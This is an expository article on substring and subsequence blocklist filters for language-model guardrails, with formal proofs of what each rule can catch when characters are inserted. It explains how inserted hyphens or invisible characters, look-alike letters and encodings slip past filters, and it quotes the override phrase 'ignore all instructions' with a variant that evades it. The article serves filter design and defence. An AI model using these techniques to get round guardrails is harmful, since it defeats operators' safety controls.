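# Substring and subsequence filters: what each can detect when characters are inserted

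## Strings, blocklists and inserted characters

A content filter is a program that checks a text and either passes or blocks it. Many filters use a blocklist, a finite list of words or phrases that the operator wants to keep out. Operators use blocklists against spam, on forums and around language models. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) includes lists of banned phrases among the guardrails that may be applied to a model's output, along with trained classifiers and second models that evaluate whether an answer is acceptable.

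A blocklist needs a rule for deciding when a text contains an entry. A substring rule blocks a text if the entry's characters appear in it as an unbroken run. A subsequence rule blocks a text if the characters appear in the same order, even with other characters between them. If the operator bans the word "hat", only the subsequence rule blocks "h-a-t".

| Text | Substring rule | Subsequence rule | What a person reads |
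|---|---|---|---|
| a red hat | blocks | blocks | the banned word |
| a red h.a.t | passes | blocks | the banned word, with full stops |
| a red hxaqt | passes | blocks | the banned word, with some effort |
| The bus was late. | passes | blocks | nothing about hats |

The substring rule misses the two texts with something between the letters. The subsequence rule catches both, but it also blocks the remark about the bus, because that sentence has an h in "The", an a in "was" and a t in "late". The substring rule has false alarms too, since it blocks "that", "what" and "chat". A substring filter always detects such embedded words, and psychologists have studied whether human readers notice them. *A Word on Words in Words*, a paper on how embedded words affect reading, cites an earlier study titled "Is there a 'hat' in 'that'?"

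### Definitions

An alphabet, usually written Σ, is a finite set of symbols. A string is a finite sequence of symbols from the alphabet, and Σ* is the set of all strings over Σ, including the empty string. Spaces and full stops count as symbols.

*Combinatorial Algorithms for Subsequence Matching* (Kosche, Koß and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition of a subsequence. A string v of length k is a subsequence of a string w = w₁w₂…wₙ if there are positions i₁ < i₂ < … < iₖ in w whose symbols, read in that order, spell v. For v to be a substring, the positions must also be consecutive. In "a red hat", the letters of "hat" are at positions 7, 8 and 9, so "hat" is both a substring and a subsequence. In "The bus was late.", a left-to-right search finds them at positions 2, 10 and 15, so "hat" is only a subsequence. A substring is often called a "factor", and a subsequence a "scattered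 factor" or "subword", but in work on language models "subword" means an unbroken piece of a word.

Every substring is a subsequence, but the reverse is not true. *Subsequence versus substring constraints in sequence pattern languages* (Engels, Tan and Van den Bussche, 2021) gives the example of "aba", which is a subsequence of "cacbcca" but not a substring of it. A filter that switches from the substring rule to the subsequence rule with the same list therefore still blocks everything it blocked before. It also blocks additional texts, which may include both banned texts it previously missed and innocent ones.

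How much more a subsequence filter blocks depends on how many subsequences a text has, and that number grows quickly with the text's length. Lamont (2021), in *Optimizing over subsequences generates context-sensitive languages*, counts 21 subsequences of length two in "example", six of which are substrings. A string of n symbols has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of positions, of which only n − 1 are adjacent. The gap is wider for a three-letter word. A message of 1,000 characters has 998 places where "hat" could appear as a substring and 166,167,000 sets of three positions where it could appear as a subsequence.

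The last basic term is language, which in formal language theory means any set of strings. The texts that a filter blocks therefore form a language, and running the filter on a text tests whether the text belongs to that language. This is true however the filter works internally, so it applies to a trained classifier that scores each text and blocks those above a cutoff as well as to a word list. The verdict must, however, depend on the text alone. A filter that makes random choices does not define a single language, and one that also looks at the user's prompt defines a language of prompt-output pairs, which is how Amer and colleagues set up their model.

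If the banned word is "hat", the substring rule blocks the language Σ\*hatΣ\*, meaning any string, then "hat", then any string. The subsequence rule blocks Σ\*hΣ\*aΣ\*tΣ\*, where any string can also appear between the letters.

Every yes-or-no filter tests membership in a language, so that observation is of little use until one asks which languages a given kind of rule can produce. Dougherty (2026), in *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses*, describes spam rules, input validation and intrusion detection in these terms, and points out that the choice of language family determines what such a system can detect at all. Members of LangSec, a school of computer security, start with the language. They want programmers to define the valid inputs as a formal language and write the input-handling code as a recogniser for it.

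The texts that an operator wants a filter to block, which Amer and colleagues call the policy, may differ from the texts it does block. A missed detection is a text in the policy that passes the filter. Security writers also call this a false negative, which NIST, the US standards institute, defines in its glossary entry *False Negative* as a security tool's failure to detect a threat it is meant to detect. A false positive is a text outside the policy that the filter blocks.

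Amer and colleagues call a filter "sound" if it has no missed detections, "permissive" if it has no false positives, and "exact" if it has neither. A filter can trivially be sound by blocking everything or permissive by passing everything, so a figure for one kind of error means little without the other. In the "hat" example, the policy is something like "texts in which a reader would find the word hat", which includes "h.a.t" but excludes "that" and the bus sentence. This set is imprecise because it depends on who is reading, which is part of the difficulty of building any filter for it.

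### The insertion threat

The attacker in what follows has one power. Starting from a text that the filter would block, they may add symbols, of any kind, anywhere and in any number. They may not remove, replace or reorder the symbols that are already there. If the original is w₁w₂…wₙ, the attacker chooses strings x₀, x₁, …, xₙ, any of which may be empty, and sends

x₀ w₁ x₁ w₂ x₂ … wₙ xₙ.

When an attacker inserts characters into a string, the original is a subsequence of the result. *Absent Subsequences in Words* (2021) describes a subsequence as what remains after one removes some letters of a string, so whenever one string is a subsequence of another, inserting the removed letters turns the shorter string into the longer one.

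The threat also requires that the reader, whether a person, a language model or some other program, can still recover the original string. Inserting fourteen characters into "hat" can produce "The bus was late.", just as inserting two can produce "h.a.t", but nobody would call the sentence an attack, because no reader gets "hat" out of it. A subsequence rule can check whether insertion could have produced the text, but not whether a reader could recover the original, which is why it gives false positives.

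Sometimes a blocked word is certain to be recovered, because later software removes the inserted character. The Unicode Consortium maintains the standard catalogue of characters for computers, and its report *Unicode Security Considerations* gives the example of a gateway that looks for the sensitive word "delete". Someone sends "deXlete", where X stands for a code that represents no character. The gateway finds no match and lets the text through. Another program then silently drops the X, which restores the word. The Consortium has not maintained the report since 2014, and newer standards partly replace it, but the example clearly shows how a filter can check a different string from the one the reader sees.

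People read less exactly than that. *Orthographic codes in visual word recognition* (Adelman and Trifonova, 2026) reviews experiments in which a researcher flashes a string of letters and then times how quickly a person recognises a word. Flashing "desrign" before DESIGN helps less than flashing the word itself but more than flashing a version with some letters replaced, so inserting a letter does less damage than replacing letters. One family of theories discussed in the paper represents a word by its subsequences of length two, which are ordered pairs of letters that need not be neighbours (CA, CT and AT for CAT). One version leaves out pairs with more than two letters between them, which would give human readers a gap limit too. The experiments involve one or two stray letters and reactions measured in milliseconds, so they are weak evidence of how people cope with a message that has padding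 after every letter.

Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) tested language models on heavily padded text in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*. They wanted to stop students from pasting exam questions into chatbots, so they put an invisible Unicode character after every character of the question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-Reasoner's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 88.5%. Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, fell from 95.6% to 57.5%. With three invisible characters after each visible one, DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved 70.6% of the problems, while Qwen3-30B solved 2.2%.

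A capable model can read text in which inserted characters separate every pair of neighboring original characters, so even padding this extreme is a real threat. But padding can also work against the attacker, since some models fail to follow the text, and Zhuo and colleagues found that the same noise hurt performance more on longer problems. The models tested date from 2025, and the larger ones in each family coped better, so today's strongest models can probably recover more than these figures suggest.

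*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) describes the closest match to this threat in the literature on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules). A suffix attack adds material after the prompt, what they call adversarial insertion adds a block somewhere inside it, and "adversarial infusion" can add single tokens at arbitrary places. Infusion includes the other two and is insertion in the sense used here, except that Kumar and colleagues limit how much the attacker can add. They knew of no attack in 2023 that needed the full generality of infusion. They also drop a requirement that researchers carried over from image recognition, that a person should not notice the change. An attacker who wants an answer from a model has no reason to care whether the prompt looks odd.

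Insertion is only one of the ways to alter a text. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021), a survey, lists it beside deleting, replacing, swapping and scrambling characters. Several of these defeat both rules at once:

- Replacement by look-alikes. The Cyrillic letter а looks like the Latin a on most screens, but it is a different symbol, so a "hat" spelled with it does not contain the banned string even as a subsequence.
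- Rewording. "Headgear" carries the meaning without the letters.
- Encoding. If writer and reader agree to shift each letter one place along the alphabet, "hat" becomes "ibu". Amer and colleagues cite a proof by Glukhov and co-workers that censorship fails, even for outputs of limited length, when the recipient can undo an encoding.

Real attackers use more than one kind of edit. TextBugger, an attack program in the survey, chooses among five: inserting a space between characters, deleting a character, swapping two characters, substituting a look-alike character, and replacing a word with one of similar meaning. Only the first is an insertion, so a filter proven to withstand every insertion would still be vulnerable to the other four.

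### Characters, words or tokens

Formal language theory takes the alphabet as given, but a filter's designer has to choose one, and the choice changes what counts as an insertion. For example, if H and h are separate symbols, "Hat" at the start of a sentence does not contain "hat" as either a substring or a subsequence.

A designer could treat whole words as the symbols. *Text-CRS* (2023), a paper on text classifiers that resist tampering, defines insertion as an attacker putting extra words between the words of the text. "Hat" is then a single symbol, and the substring and subsequence rules give the same result for a one-symbol pattern because nothing can be inserted inside it. This removes the false positives on "that" and on the bus, but both rules miss "h.a.t", which no longer contains the symbol "hat". The rules differ only for phrases. For example, a ban on "red hat" catches "red woolly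 hat" if it matches subsequences, but not if it matches substrings.

Language models and most current classifiers read tokens, which are often parts of words and are produced by a separate program called the tokeniser. Zhuo and colleagues show that inserting an invisible character after each letter of "the", which a model normally handles as one token, turns the word into six tokens, three of them single letters and three of them noise. This edit is a pure insertion at the character level, where the original word is still present as a subsequence, but a replacement at the token level, where six other tokens take the place of the original.

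Kumar and colleagues define their attack modes over tokens, so a defence that holds against inserted tokens may not hold against inserted characters. Any claim that a filter withstands insertion is incomplete unless it specifies the unit inserted, such as tokens or characters.

Once an alphabet is chosen, three questions remain about the two rules. The first is what a finite list of banned substrings or banned subsequences can express, and what no finite list can. The second is how much closing the difference between the rules adds to the list size and the number of false alarms. The third is whether the difference matters in practice, both for filters that clean up a text before matching it and for classifiers that do not match strings.

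## What a list of banned substrings can express

A program can run a substring blocklist by comparing each entry with every position in the text, but the work then grows with the length of the list. In *Efficient String Matching* (1975), Aho and Corasick described a machine that searches for all the entries in a single pass through the text. They developed it for a library search program at Bell Laboratories, and programmers still use it to match large word lists.

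### How the filter runs

Suppose an operator bans "hat", "ham" and "tea". The machine has a state for each prefix of an entry ("h", "ha", "hat", "ham", "t", "te" and "tea") and a start state for when no entry is under way. There are eight states in total because "hat" and "ham" share the states for "h" and "ha".

The machine moves forward if the next character continues an entry. Otherwise it falls back to a shorter state and tries the character again from there. The shorter state is the longest ending of the current one that also begins an entry. The machine falls back from "hat" to "t", because "tea" begins with "t". It falls back from "ha" to the start, because no entry begins with "a". The program works out all the fallbacks when it builds the machine, before it reads any text.

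The innocent word "chateau" contains two of the three entries:

| Character read | State afterwards | Entry found |
|---|---|---|
| c | start | |
| h | "h" | |
| a | "ha" | |
| t | "hat" | hat |
| e | "te" | |
| a | "tea" | tea |
| u | start | |

When the machine reads the e, no entry continues "hat", so it falls back to "t" and moves forward to "te". It finds both entries, although they overlap, and never goes back over the text.

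Aho and Corasick prove that after each character, the machine's state corresponds to the longest ending of the text so far that matches the beginning of an entry. This is why inserting one character into a banned string defeats the filter. When the machine reads "h-a-t", the h puts it in state "h". No entry contains a hyphen, so the hyphen sends the machine back to the start, and when it reaches the a, its state no longer records the h.

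The machine has at most one state more than the list has characters, and building it takes time proportional to the total length of the entries. On a text of n characters it makes fewer than 2n moves, however long the list is, because every fallback shortens the state and only a forward move can lengthen it. For example, "Chateau" takes nine moves, two of them fallbacks. With a larger table, the machine can skip the fallbacks and make exactly one move per character. According to cp-algorithms' *Aho-Corasick algorithm*, building that table in full takes time proportional to the total length of the entries multiplied by the size of the alphabet, which is large for Unicode text. Aho and Corasick kept the table small by giving each state a default move and storing only the exceptions.

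In a sample run of the library program, a search for 24 keywords took 0.21 hours of processor time, while the older method of trying each keyword in turn took 1.27 hours. Going from 15 keywords to 24 added only 0.03 hours. A modern blocklist of 10,000 entries averaging ten characters would need at most 100,001 states, so speed does not limit substring filters.

### Word filters in current products

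Vendors of AI services offer word lists to supplement trained classifiers, often for terms that matter to one customer, such as competitors' names. Amazon Bedrock, a service for running language models, lets an operator ban up to 10,000 custom words or phrases in prompts and answers, with at most three words per phrase. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes the rule as "exact match", which doesn't make clear whether a ban on "hat" would also block "that".

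Microsoft's *Use a blocklist in Azure OpenAI* gives a maximum of 10,000 terms per list and 1,000 characters per entry. The operator marks each entry as an exact match or a regular expression, a pattern that can include instructions such as "any characters here". A related service, Azure AI Content Safety, allows 10,000 terms across all lists and 128 characters per entry. Microsoft tells its customers that the default AI classifiers are sufficient for most moderation and that blocklists are for items specific to their own use.

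Other vendors are clearer about banned words that appear inside longer words. TrueFoundry's *Word Filtering*, written for a gateway between applications and models, gives whole-word matching as the default. *Denied words*, a help page for a chatbot platform, explains that a ban on "crypto" catches "CRYPTO" and "crypto!" but not "Cryptography". Stream's moderation software also matches whole words and ignores adjacent punctuation. It can detect plurals and "leet speak", in which digits replace letters.

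Protect AI's open-source scanner, LLM Guard, lets the operator choose between matching whole words and matching a string wherever it appears. An example in the documentation uses the second mode, ignoring case, to ban the names of financial companies. The list includes "Citi" and "Fidelity", so it would also block "cities" and "infidelity". A missing comma in the same example joins "Chase" and "M1 Finance" into a single entry, "ChaseM1 Finance", so the list as printed bans neither name on its own.

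Most of these tools ignore case unless the operator changes a setting. ByteChef, an automation platform, ignores case by default, and Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails* describes a separate case setting for each keyword. Cloudera's sample keywords include "ignore all instructions", a typical opening for an attempt to override a model's instructions. A substring filter with that keyword does not match "ignore all previous instructions".

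None of these settings changes the kind of rule the filter enforces, because each still bans a finite list of strings. If the filter ignores case, a ban on "hat" covers eight strings, one for each way of capitalising the three letters. If it matches only whole words, the ban covers "hat" with a space, a punctuation mark or an end of the text on each side. That list is longer, but none of its strings has more than five characters. Aho and Corasick's library program had whole-word matching in the 1970s, so that a search for "ion" would not return every title containing "motion".

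Approximate matching can also be expressed as a finite list of banned substrings, because only finitely many strings are within a fixed number of edits of a given word. The BanList tool from Guardrails AI counts a string as a match if it is within a set number of single-character edits of a banned word, one by default. In the documentation's example, the banned words are "codename" and "athena", and the tool rejects a sentence that contains "code name A T H E N A". "code name" matches because the added space is a single edit. "A T H E N A" has five added spaces, so it would match only with a higher limit or if the tool removed spaces first.

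Regular expressions can express more than a list of banned substrings, although many do not. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails*, a guide to an open-source toolkit, gives a pattern that matches "apikey", "api_key" and "api-key" as whole words. The pattern allows for one inserted character at one position, so a list of three strings would do the same job. But no finite list can replace a pattern that allows a gap of any length.

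### Strictly local and locally testable languages

Proving that last claim requires an exact definition of what a finite list can do. Rogers and Lambert (2019) give the standard definitions in *Extracting Subregular constraints from Regular stringsets*, where they use them to study stress patterns in human languages. They put the markers ⋊ before each string and ⋉ after it, so "⋊hat" occurs only in a string that begins with "hat".

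A language is strictly k-local if it consists of exactly the texts that contain none of the substrings on a forbidden list, each at most k symbols long including any markers. It is strictly local if this is true for some k. Here, the language is the set of texts that a filter passes, and k is the filter's window length. The filter for "hat", "ham" and "tea" passes a strictly 3-local language. If it matched only whole words, the language would be strictly 5-local.

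A window of a few symbols is enough for many natural patterns. Rogers and Lambert cite their group's earlier finding that roughly 75% of the stress patterns in a large database were strictly local with a window of six symbols or fewer.

A strictly local filter blocks any text that contains even one forbidden substring. Operators may want a more flexible rule, such as one that blocks texts containing both "red" and "hat" unless they also contain "museum". A language is locally testable if it can be defined by combining substring tests, which may use the markers, with "and", "or" and "not". The verdict then depends only on which substrings of length up to k occur in the marked text. Such rules are as old as the matching algorithm, since users of the library program could ask for every title that contained both "ion" and "bombardment". LLM Guard's examples include a switch called "contains_all",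 whose name suggests that the tool acts only if all the entries are present.

*On Languages Piecewise Testable in the Strict Sense* (Rogers, Heinz and colleagues) places both classes in a hierarchy. Strictly local languages are at the bottom, with locally testable languages above them. Next are the locally threshold testable languages, which add counting up to a fixed number, as in "block the text if 'free' occurs three times". At the top are the regular languages, which include every language that a machine with finitely many states can recognise. A subsequence filter is such a machine, so its language is regular, but this doesn't settle whether it also belongs to one of the lower classes.

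### Why no plain list can cover every gap

Suppose an operator wants to ban the subsequence "ab" in texts written with the letters a, b and c. This means blocking every text in which an a appears anywhere before a b. Suppose also that a list of forbidden substrings enforces this rule exactly, and that its longest entry has k symbols.

The filter must pass two texts, an a followed by k − 1 c's and k − 1 c's followed by a b, because neither has an a before a b. Overlapping them so that they share the c's gives an a, k − 1 c's and a b, which breaks the rule. This combined text is k + 1 symbols long, so no window of k symbols contains both the a and the b. Any window that contains the a also occurs in the first text, and any other window occurs in the second, including windows with a marker. Since neither of the harmless texts contains a forbidden substring, the combined text does not contain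 one either, and the filter passes it. The list therefore does not enforce the rule, and since k could be any number, no finite list does.

If a filter checks six characters at a time and allows "h-----" and "-----at", it must also allow "h-----at", because every six-character stretch of that string appears in one of the other two. Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety limits each entry to 128 characters, so the same reasoning applies to any list of exact strings. If the list allows an h followed by 127 hyphens, and 127 hyphens followed by "at", it must also allow an h followed by 127 hyphens and "at". Whole-word matching also checks one character on each side of the entry, so the example then needs 129 hyphens.

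An operator could respond by banning long runs of hyphens. The proof then fails, because the filter no longer passes the two harmless texts, but it now produces a false positive whenever someone types a dashed line between paragraphs. Many other characters could also fill the gap, and the operator would have to ban long runs of each of them and of every mixture.

The general principle behind the proof is suffix substitution. If two texts in a strictly k-local language share a stretch of k − 1 symbols, then joining the first text up to the end of that stretch with what follows the stretch in the second gives another text in the language. Rogers and Lambert state that a language is strictly k-local if and only if this property always holds. Their reason is that if a symbol may follow a given stretch of k − 1 symbols in one text, it may follow that stretch in every text.

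By the same principle, a plain list cannot express "and". Suppose the rule blocks only texts that contain both "red" and "hat". The filter must pass "red" followed by a long filler, and it must pass the same filler followed by "hat". A plain list must then also pass "red", the filler and "hat" in sequence, which the rule should block.

A program can also check whether a rule is strictly local. It takes a machine that enforces the rule, starts a copy in every state, and feeds all the copies the same characters. If the rule is strictly k-local, any k − 1 characters bring all the copies that have not yet blocked into the same state. For the ban on the subsequence "ab", the machine has two states before it blocks, "no a so far" and "at least one a so far". Reading a c changes neither state, so the two copies stay in different states however many c's they read, and the rule is not strictly k-local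 for any k. Rogers and Lambert point out that the program only needs to track pairs of states, so the work grows with the square of the number of states.

### Why "and", "or" and "not" do not help

Suffix substitution does not apply to locally testable rules, which can require or permit substrings as well as forbid them. A different argument covers these rules. Compare two strings:

- cccacccbccc
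- cccbcccaccc

A filter for strings with an a before a b should block "cccacccbccc" and pass "cccbcccaccc". But each three-letter substring occurs equally often in both: "ccc" three times, and "cca", "cac", "acc", "ccb", "cbc" and "bcc" once each. Shorter substrings also occur equally often in both, and both strings begin and end with "ccc". Any rule built from tests on substrings of up to three letters must therefore pass both strings, missing the first, or block both, producing a false positive on the second.

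The example extends to windows of any length k if each "ccc" becomes a run of k c's. No window can then contain both the a and the b. For each position in the window, each string has exactly one window with the a there and c's everywhere else, and the same holds for the b. All remaining windows consist of c's, and the strings have equally many of those because they are equally long. The two strings therefore contain the same substrings of length k, each the same number of times.

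The two strings also have the same substring counts, so a rule that counts substrings fails too, and the ban on the subsequence "ab" is not locally threshold testable either. Both strings would get the same spam score from a filter that adds points for every three-character substring, whatever the points are. The example also works with "hat", since "---h---at---" and "---at---h---" contain the same three-character substrings equally often, but only the first contains "hat" as a subsequence.

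Engels and colleagues prove the limit with just two letters. Their pattern is the subsequence "aba", and they consider any rule that combines substring tests of at most m letters, including tests on how the string begins and ends. Their first string has two a's, with m + 1 b's before, between and after them. The second has one a, with m + 1 b's on either side. For m = 3, these are "bbbbabbbbabbbb" and "bbbbabbbb". Only the first contains "aba" as a subsequence.

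The two a's in the first string have m + 1 b's between them, so no run of up to m letters can contain both. The runs of up to m letters in the first string are therefore exactly those with at most one a, and the same runs occur in the second string. A test at the beginning or end of a string can reach only b's, so it succeeds on both strings or on neither. No test is long enough to match a whole string. Every test therefore gives the same result for both strings, and so does every combination of tests with "and", "or" and "not".

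This proof does not need a separate padding character, because the filler is one of the pattern's own letters. But a rule that counts letters would tell these two strings apart, since one has two a's and the other has one. Counting cannot distinguish the strings padded with c's, but those strings need a third letter. The result of Engels and colleagues is one part of a larger theorem, and another part shows that combinations of subsequence tests cannot express a substring rule.

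### Long gaps and real filters

All these proofs require a gap at least about as long as the filter's window. A finite list can cover gaps up to a fixed length, although the list may be very long. The proofs also concern the best list anyone could write. An ordinary blocklist contains little besides the banned words, so inserting a single hyphen into a word is enough to get past it. How often a real filter fails depends on its list and on what people send, and the theorems give no figure for that.

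A reader may well not recognize "hat" in an h followed by 127 hyphens and "at", so a visible gap of that length is of little use to an attacker. Invisible characters are a more serious problem because, if the software displays nothing for them, the word looks intact however many are inserted, while the filter still has to match the word across the whole gap.

Operators can write subsequence rules if their tools support regular expressions, as Microsoft's blocklists and the AI gateway described in *Configure Keyword Guardrails* do. The pattern `h.*a.*t` is the subsequence rule for "hat", provided that the dot also matches line breaks. An operator who adds it to a list of exact words will also block "The bus was late."

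## What a list of banned subsequences can express

A program can enforce the rule `h.*a.*t` with just one pointer per banned word, which marks the next letter to match. For "hat", the pointer starts at the h. When the program reads the marked letter, it moves the pointer to the next letter, and it ignores all other characters. It blocks the text once it has matched the last letter.

On "The bus was late.", the pointer passes the last letter of "hat" at the t in "late", and the program blocks the text without reading the last two characters. The program can always safely take the first letter that fits. If a text contains "hat" as a subsequence starting from a later h, it also contains one starting from the first h, because everything after the later h also comes after the first. The same is true of the a and the t, so the program never has to go back and try another match.

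For a word of m letters, the pointer has m + 1 possible positions, including the one after the last letter, so the program is a machine with m + 1 states. Rogers and colleagues prove that no machine with fewer states can do the job. If a machine were in the same state after "h" as after "ha", it would give the same result for "ht" and "hat", but only "hat" contains the banned word. The same argument applies to any two beginnings of a word, since the letters that complete the longer one do not complete the shorter one.

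The Aho-Corasick automaton for the single word "hat" has four states, as does a subsequence matcher that keeps a pointer to the next letter to match. If a hyphen follows the h, the automaton returns to its start state, but the pointer stays on the a.

### Lists of many words

For a longer list, the program runs the pointers side by side. Checking every pointer at every character would be slow with 10,000 words, but the program can group the pointers by the letter each must match next and check only the group for the character it has just read. The pointers never move backwards, so together they make at most as many moves as the list has characters. For 10,000 entries averaging ten characters, that is at most 100,000 moves for a text of any length, plus one lookup per character, so speed does not limit subsequence filters either.

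The program must store 10,000 positions, whereas Aho and Corasick's machine is in one state at a time. Merging all the positions into a single machine of that kind can be impractical. Karandikar, Niewerth and Schnoebelen (2014), in *On the state complexity of closures and interiors of regular languages*, analyse the list "aa", "bb", "cc" and so on for each letter of the alphabet. As a subsequence blocklist, it blocks every text in which some letter occurs more than once.

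A machine that enforces this rule in one pass must track which letters have occurred. If two beginnings without repeats use different sets of letters, some letter is in only one of the sets, and adding it creates a repeat in only one of the texts. The machine therefore needs a separate state for every set of letters, plus one for blocked texts, which makes 2ᵏ + 1 states for k letters. For 26 letters, that is 67,108,865 states, while the pointer method stores 26 small numbers. If the same 26 entries are banned as substrings instead, an Aho-Corasick machine needs only 53 states.

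This list is the worst case for its size. Karandikar and colleagues show that if a machine with n states can recognise the words on a list, the subsequence rule for that list never needs more than 2ⁿ⁻² + 1 states. With a two-letter alphabet, the maximum number of states grows more slowly, but still exponentially in a root of n.

The number of states grows because the machine must be in one state at a time. If it can be in several states at once, adding a loop from every state back to itself on every symbol is enough, and the machine that recognises the list needs no extra states. Running the pointers side by side also avoids the growth. Some regular-expression engines compile patterns into a machine with one state at a time, so an operator who joins thousands of patterns like `h.*a.*t` into one expression may run into this growth.

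### Strictly piecewise and piecewise testable languages

As with strictly local languages, a language here is the set of texts that a filter passes. It is strictly k-piecewise if it consists of exactly the texts that contain nothing from a list of banned subsequences, each at most k symbols long, and strictly piecewise if this is true for some k. The subsequence filter for "hat" passes a strictly 3-piecewise language because "hat" has three letters, however far apart they are in the text.

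Rogers and colleagues studied this class because it describes sound patterns in human languages. In Tsuut'ina, a language of Alberta, a sound like s cannot come anywhere before a sound like sh in the same word, although the reverse order is allowed. This rule bans one subsequence of two sounds.

A language is piecewise testable if it can be defined by combining subsequence tests with "and", "or" and "not". Whether a text belongs to the language then depends only on which subsequences of up to some fixed length k it contains.

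Unlike a plain list of substrings, a plain list of subsequences can express "and". To block texts that contain both "red" and "hat" as subsequences, the operator lists all 20 ways of interleaving the two words while keeping each word's letters in order, from "redhat" to "hatred". A subsequence list can also count single symbols. For example, the entry "!!!" blocks every text with at least three exclamation marks, wherever they are.

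"Not" allows a rule to have exceptions, which a plain list can't express. A rule that blocks text containing both "red" and "hat" unless it also contains "museum" is piecewise testable, but an attacker can get past it by adding "museum".

### Blocked texts stay blocked

Suppose a text contains a banned word v as a subsequence. However many symbols an attacker inserts, the original symbols stay in the same order, so the new text still contains v as a subsequence and the filter still blocks it. The set of texts that a subsequence blocklist blocks is therefore closed under insertion.

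The converse also holds over a finite alphabet. If inserting characters anywhere in a blocked string always produces another blocked string, then some finite list of banned subsequences blocks exactly the same strings as the filter, however the filter works.

A blocked text is minimal if the filter passes every shorter text that deletion can produce from it. Every blocked text contains a minimal one as a subsequence, because we can delete symbols until no shorter version is blocked, which leaves a minimal text. Conversely, every text that contains a minimal one is blocked, because the blocked set is closed under insertion. A subsequence blocklist of the minimal texts therefore reproduces the filter exactly.

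There are only finitely many minimal texts. This follows from Higman's lemma, which states that in every infinite sequence of strings over a finite alphabet, some string is a subsequence of a later one. No minimal text is a subsequence of another, so there cannot be infinitely many. *Languages recognised by finite semigroups, and their generalisations* (2020) states the lemma in terms of languages closed under insertion.

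The survey *Dickson's Lemma, Higman's Theorem and Beyond* (2018) proves the lemma by considering a smallest counterexample. An infinite sequence is bad if no string in it is a subsequence of a later one. If bad sequences exist, we can build one by choosing the shortest string that can begin a bad sequence, then the shortest that can come next, and so on. None of these strings is empty, because the empty string is a subsequence of every string.

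Since the alphabet is finite, infinitely many of the strings begin with the same letter, say h. Consider a new sequence made up of everything before the first of these strings, followed by only the strings that begin with h, with that h removed. It has a shorter string where the first h-string stood. If the new sequence were bad, the construction would have chosen that shorter string, so the new sequence is not bad. Some string in it is therefore a subsequence of a later one. This remains true when the h's are put back, whether on both strings or only the later one. The original sequence was therefore not bad, which is a contradiction.

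The proof works only for a finite alphabet. With infinitely many symbols, the one-symbol strings would form an infinite list in which none contains another. Unicode and the token vocabularies of language models are finite, so real filters meet this condition.

The lemma does not limit the length of the finite list. In *Active learning of upward-closed sets of words*, Aristote (2025) gives the example of a rule that blocks every text with at least n symbols. This rule is closed under insertion, but its minimal texts are all the strings of exactly n symbols. In *Quick Brown Fox in Formal Languages*, Inaba (2018) studies texts that use every letter of the alphabet. The minimal ones use each letter exactly once, so there is one for every ordering of the alphabet. The table compares these rules for a 26-letter alphabet.

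| What the rule blocks | Entries in the shortest subsequence list | States in the smallest machine |
|---|---|---|
| texts containing "hat" as a subsequence | 1 | 4 |
| texts in which some letter occurs twice | 26 | 67,108,865 |
| texts of ten or more letters | 141,167,095,653,376 | 11 |
| texts that use every letter | about 4 × 10²⁶ | 67,108,864 |

Either description can be far larger than the other, so an operator may be better off with a machine for one rule and a list for another. But if the machine has n states, no entry in the list is longer than n − 1 symbols. *The height of piecewise-testable languages and the complexity of the logic* (2015) explains that a machine never visits the same state twice while reading a minimal blocked text, because cutting out the characters between the two visits would leave a shorter blocked text. A program can therefore find the whole list by trying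 every string of up to n − 1 symbols.

### What this means for trained classifiers

Suppose a filter's decision depends only on the text, and inserting characters never gets a blocked text past it. Then the filter blocks exactly the texts that some finite list of banned subsequences would block. This applies even to a trained classifier.

Writing that list down may be impossible. Karandikar and colleagues point out that no procedure can construct the machine for every starting language. Aristote describes an algorithm that computes the list, but it needs answers to questions such as whether the filter blocks any text made up only of certain letters. Such a question can cover infinitely many texts, so running a classifier on samples cannot answer it.

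Training on examples is also an unreliable way to get a network to enforce a subsequence rule. Avcu, Shibata and Heinz (2017), in *Subregular Complexity and Deep Learning*, trained two kinds of recurrent network, which read a string one symbol at a time, to tell whether strings from a four-letter alphabet obeyed a rule. Three of the rules each banned a single subsequence, and three each banned four substrings. The networks did better than chance on every rule, but did worse on the two most complex subsequence rules than on the matching substring rules. A lack of data probably doesn't explain this, because a classical learning algorithm did well on the same data for almost all the subsequence rules. The experiment shows that subsequence rules can be hard to learn, but not how the much newer networks in current filters would do.

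### The smallest filter for one word

Suppose an operator bans only "hat" and wants the ban to hold no matter how many symbols an attacker inserts. The filter must block "hat" and every text made from it by inserting symbols. These are the texts that contain "hat" as a subsequence. The subsequence filter blocks exactly these texts, so any other filter that meets the requirement must block all of them too.

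Any filter, trained or not, that blocks "hat" no matter how many characters are inserted also blocks "The bus was late," because that sentence is "hat" with other characters added. An operator who wants the sentence to pass has to accept protection against a weaker attacker, such as one who can insert only a few characters or certain kinds of characters.

A filter may block some texts that stay blocked no matter what characters are inserted. Karandikar and colleagues call the set of such texts the upward interior of the blocked set. For the substring filter for "hat", this set is empty, because an attacker can put a hyphen after every character of any text, and the result no longer contains "hat" as a substring.

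If a filter's blocked texts stay blocked after any number of insertions and deletions, the filter must block either every text or none. If it blocks one text, it must also block the empty text, because an attacker can delete every character. It must then block every text, because any text can be made by inserting characters into the empty one.

Replacement by look-alikes is easier to handle, provided it goes in one direction. Aristote's version of the theorem allows an ordering on the alphabet, so that an attacker may insert symbols and replace a symbol with a higher-ranked one. If the Cyrillic а ranks above the Latin a, a filter that keeps blocking a text after any of these edits still corresponds to a finite list. Each entry then blocks every text that these edits can produce from it.

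### Why subsequence tests cannot express a substring rule

Engels and colleagues, who proved that no combination of substring tests can express a subsequence rule, also proved the reverse. They consider the rule "the text contains 'aba' as a substring" and any combination of subsequence tests of at most m letters. Their two strings are a(ba)ᵐ⁺¹ and a(bba)ᵐ⁺¹, where the exponent means that the bracketed part occurs m + 1 times. For m = 3, these are:

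- ababababa
- abbabbabbabba

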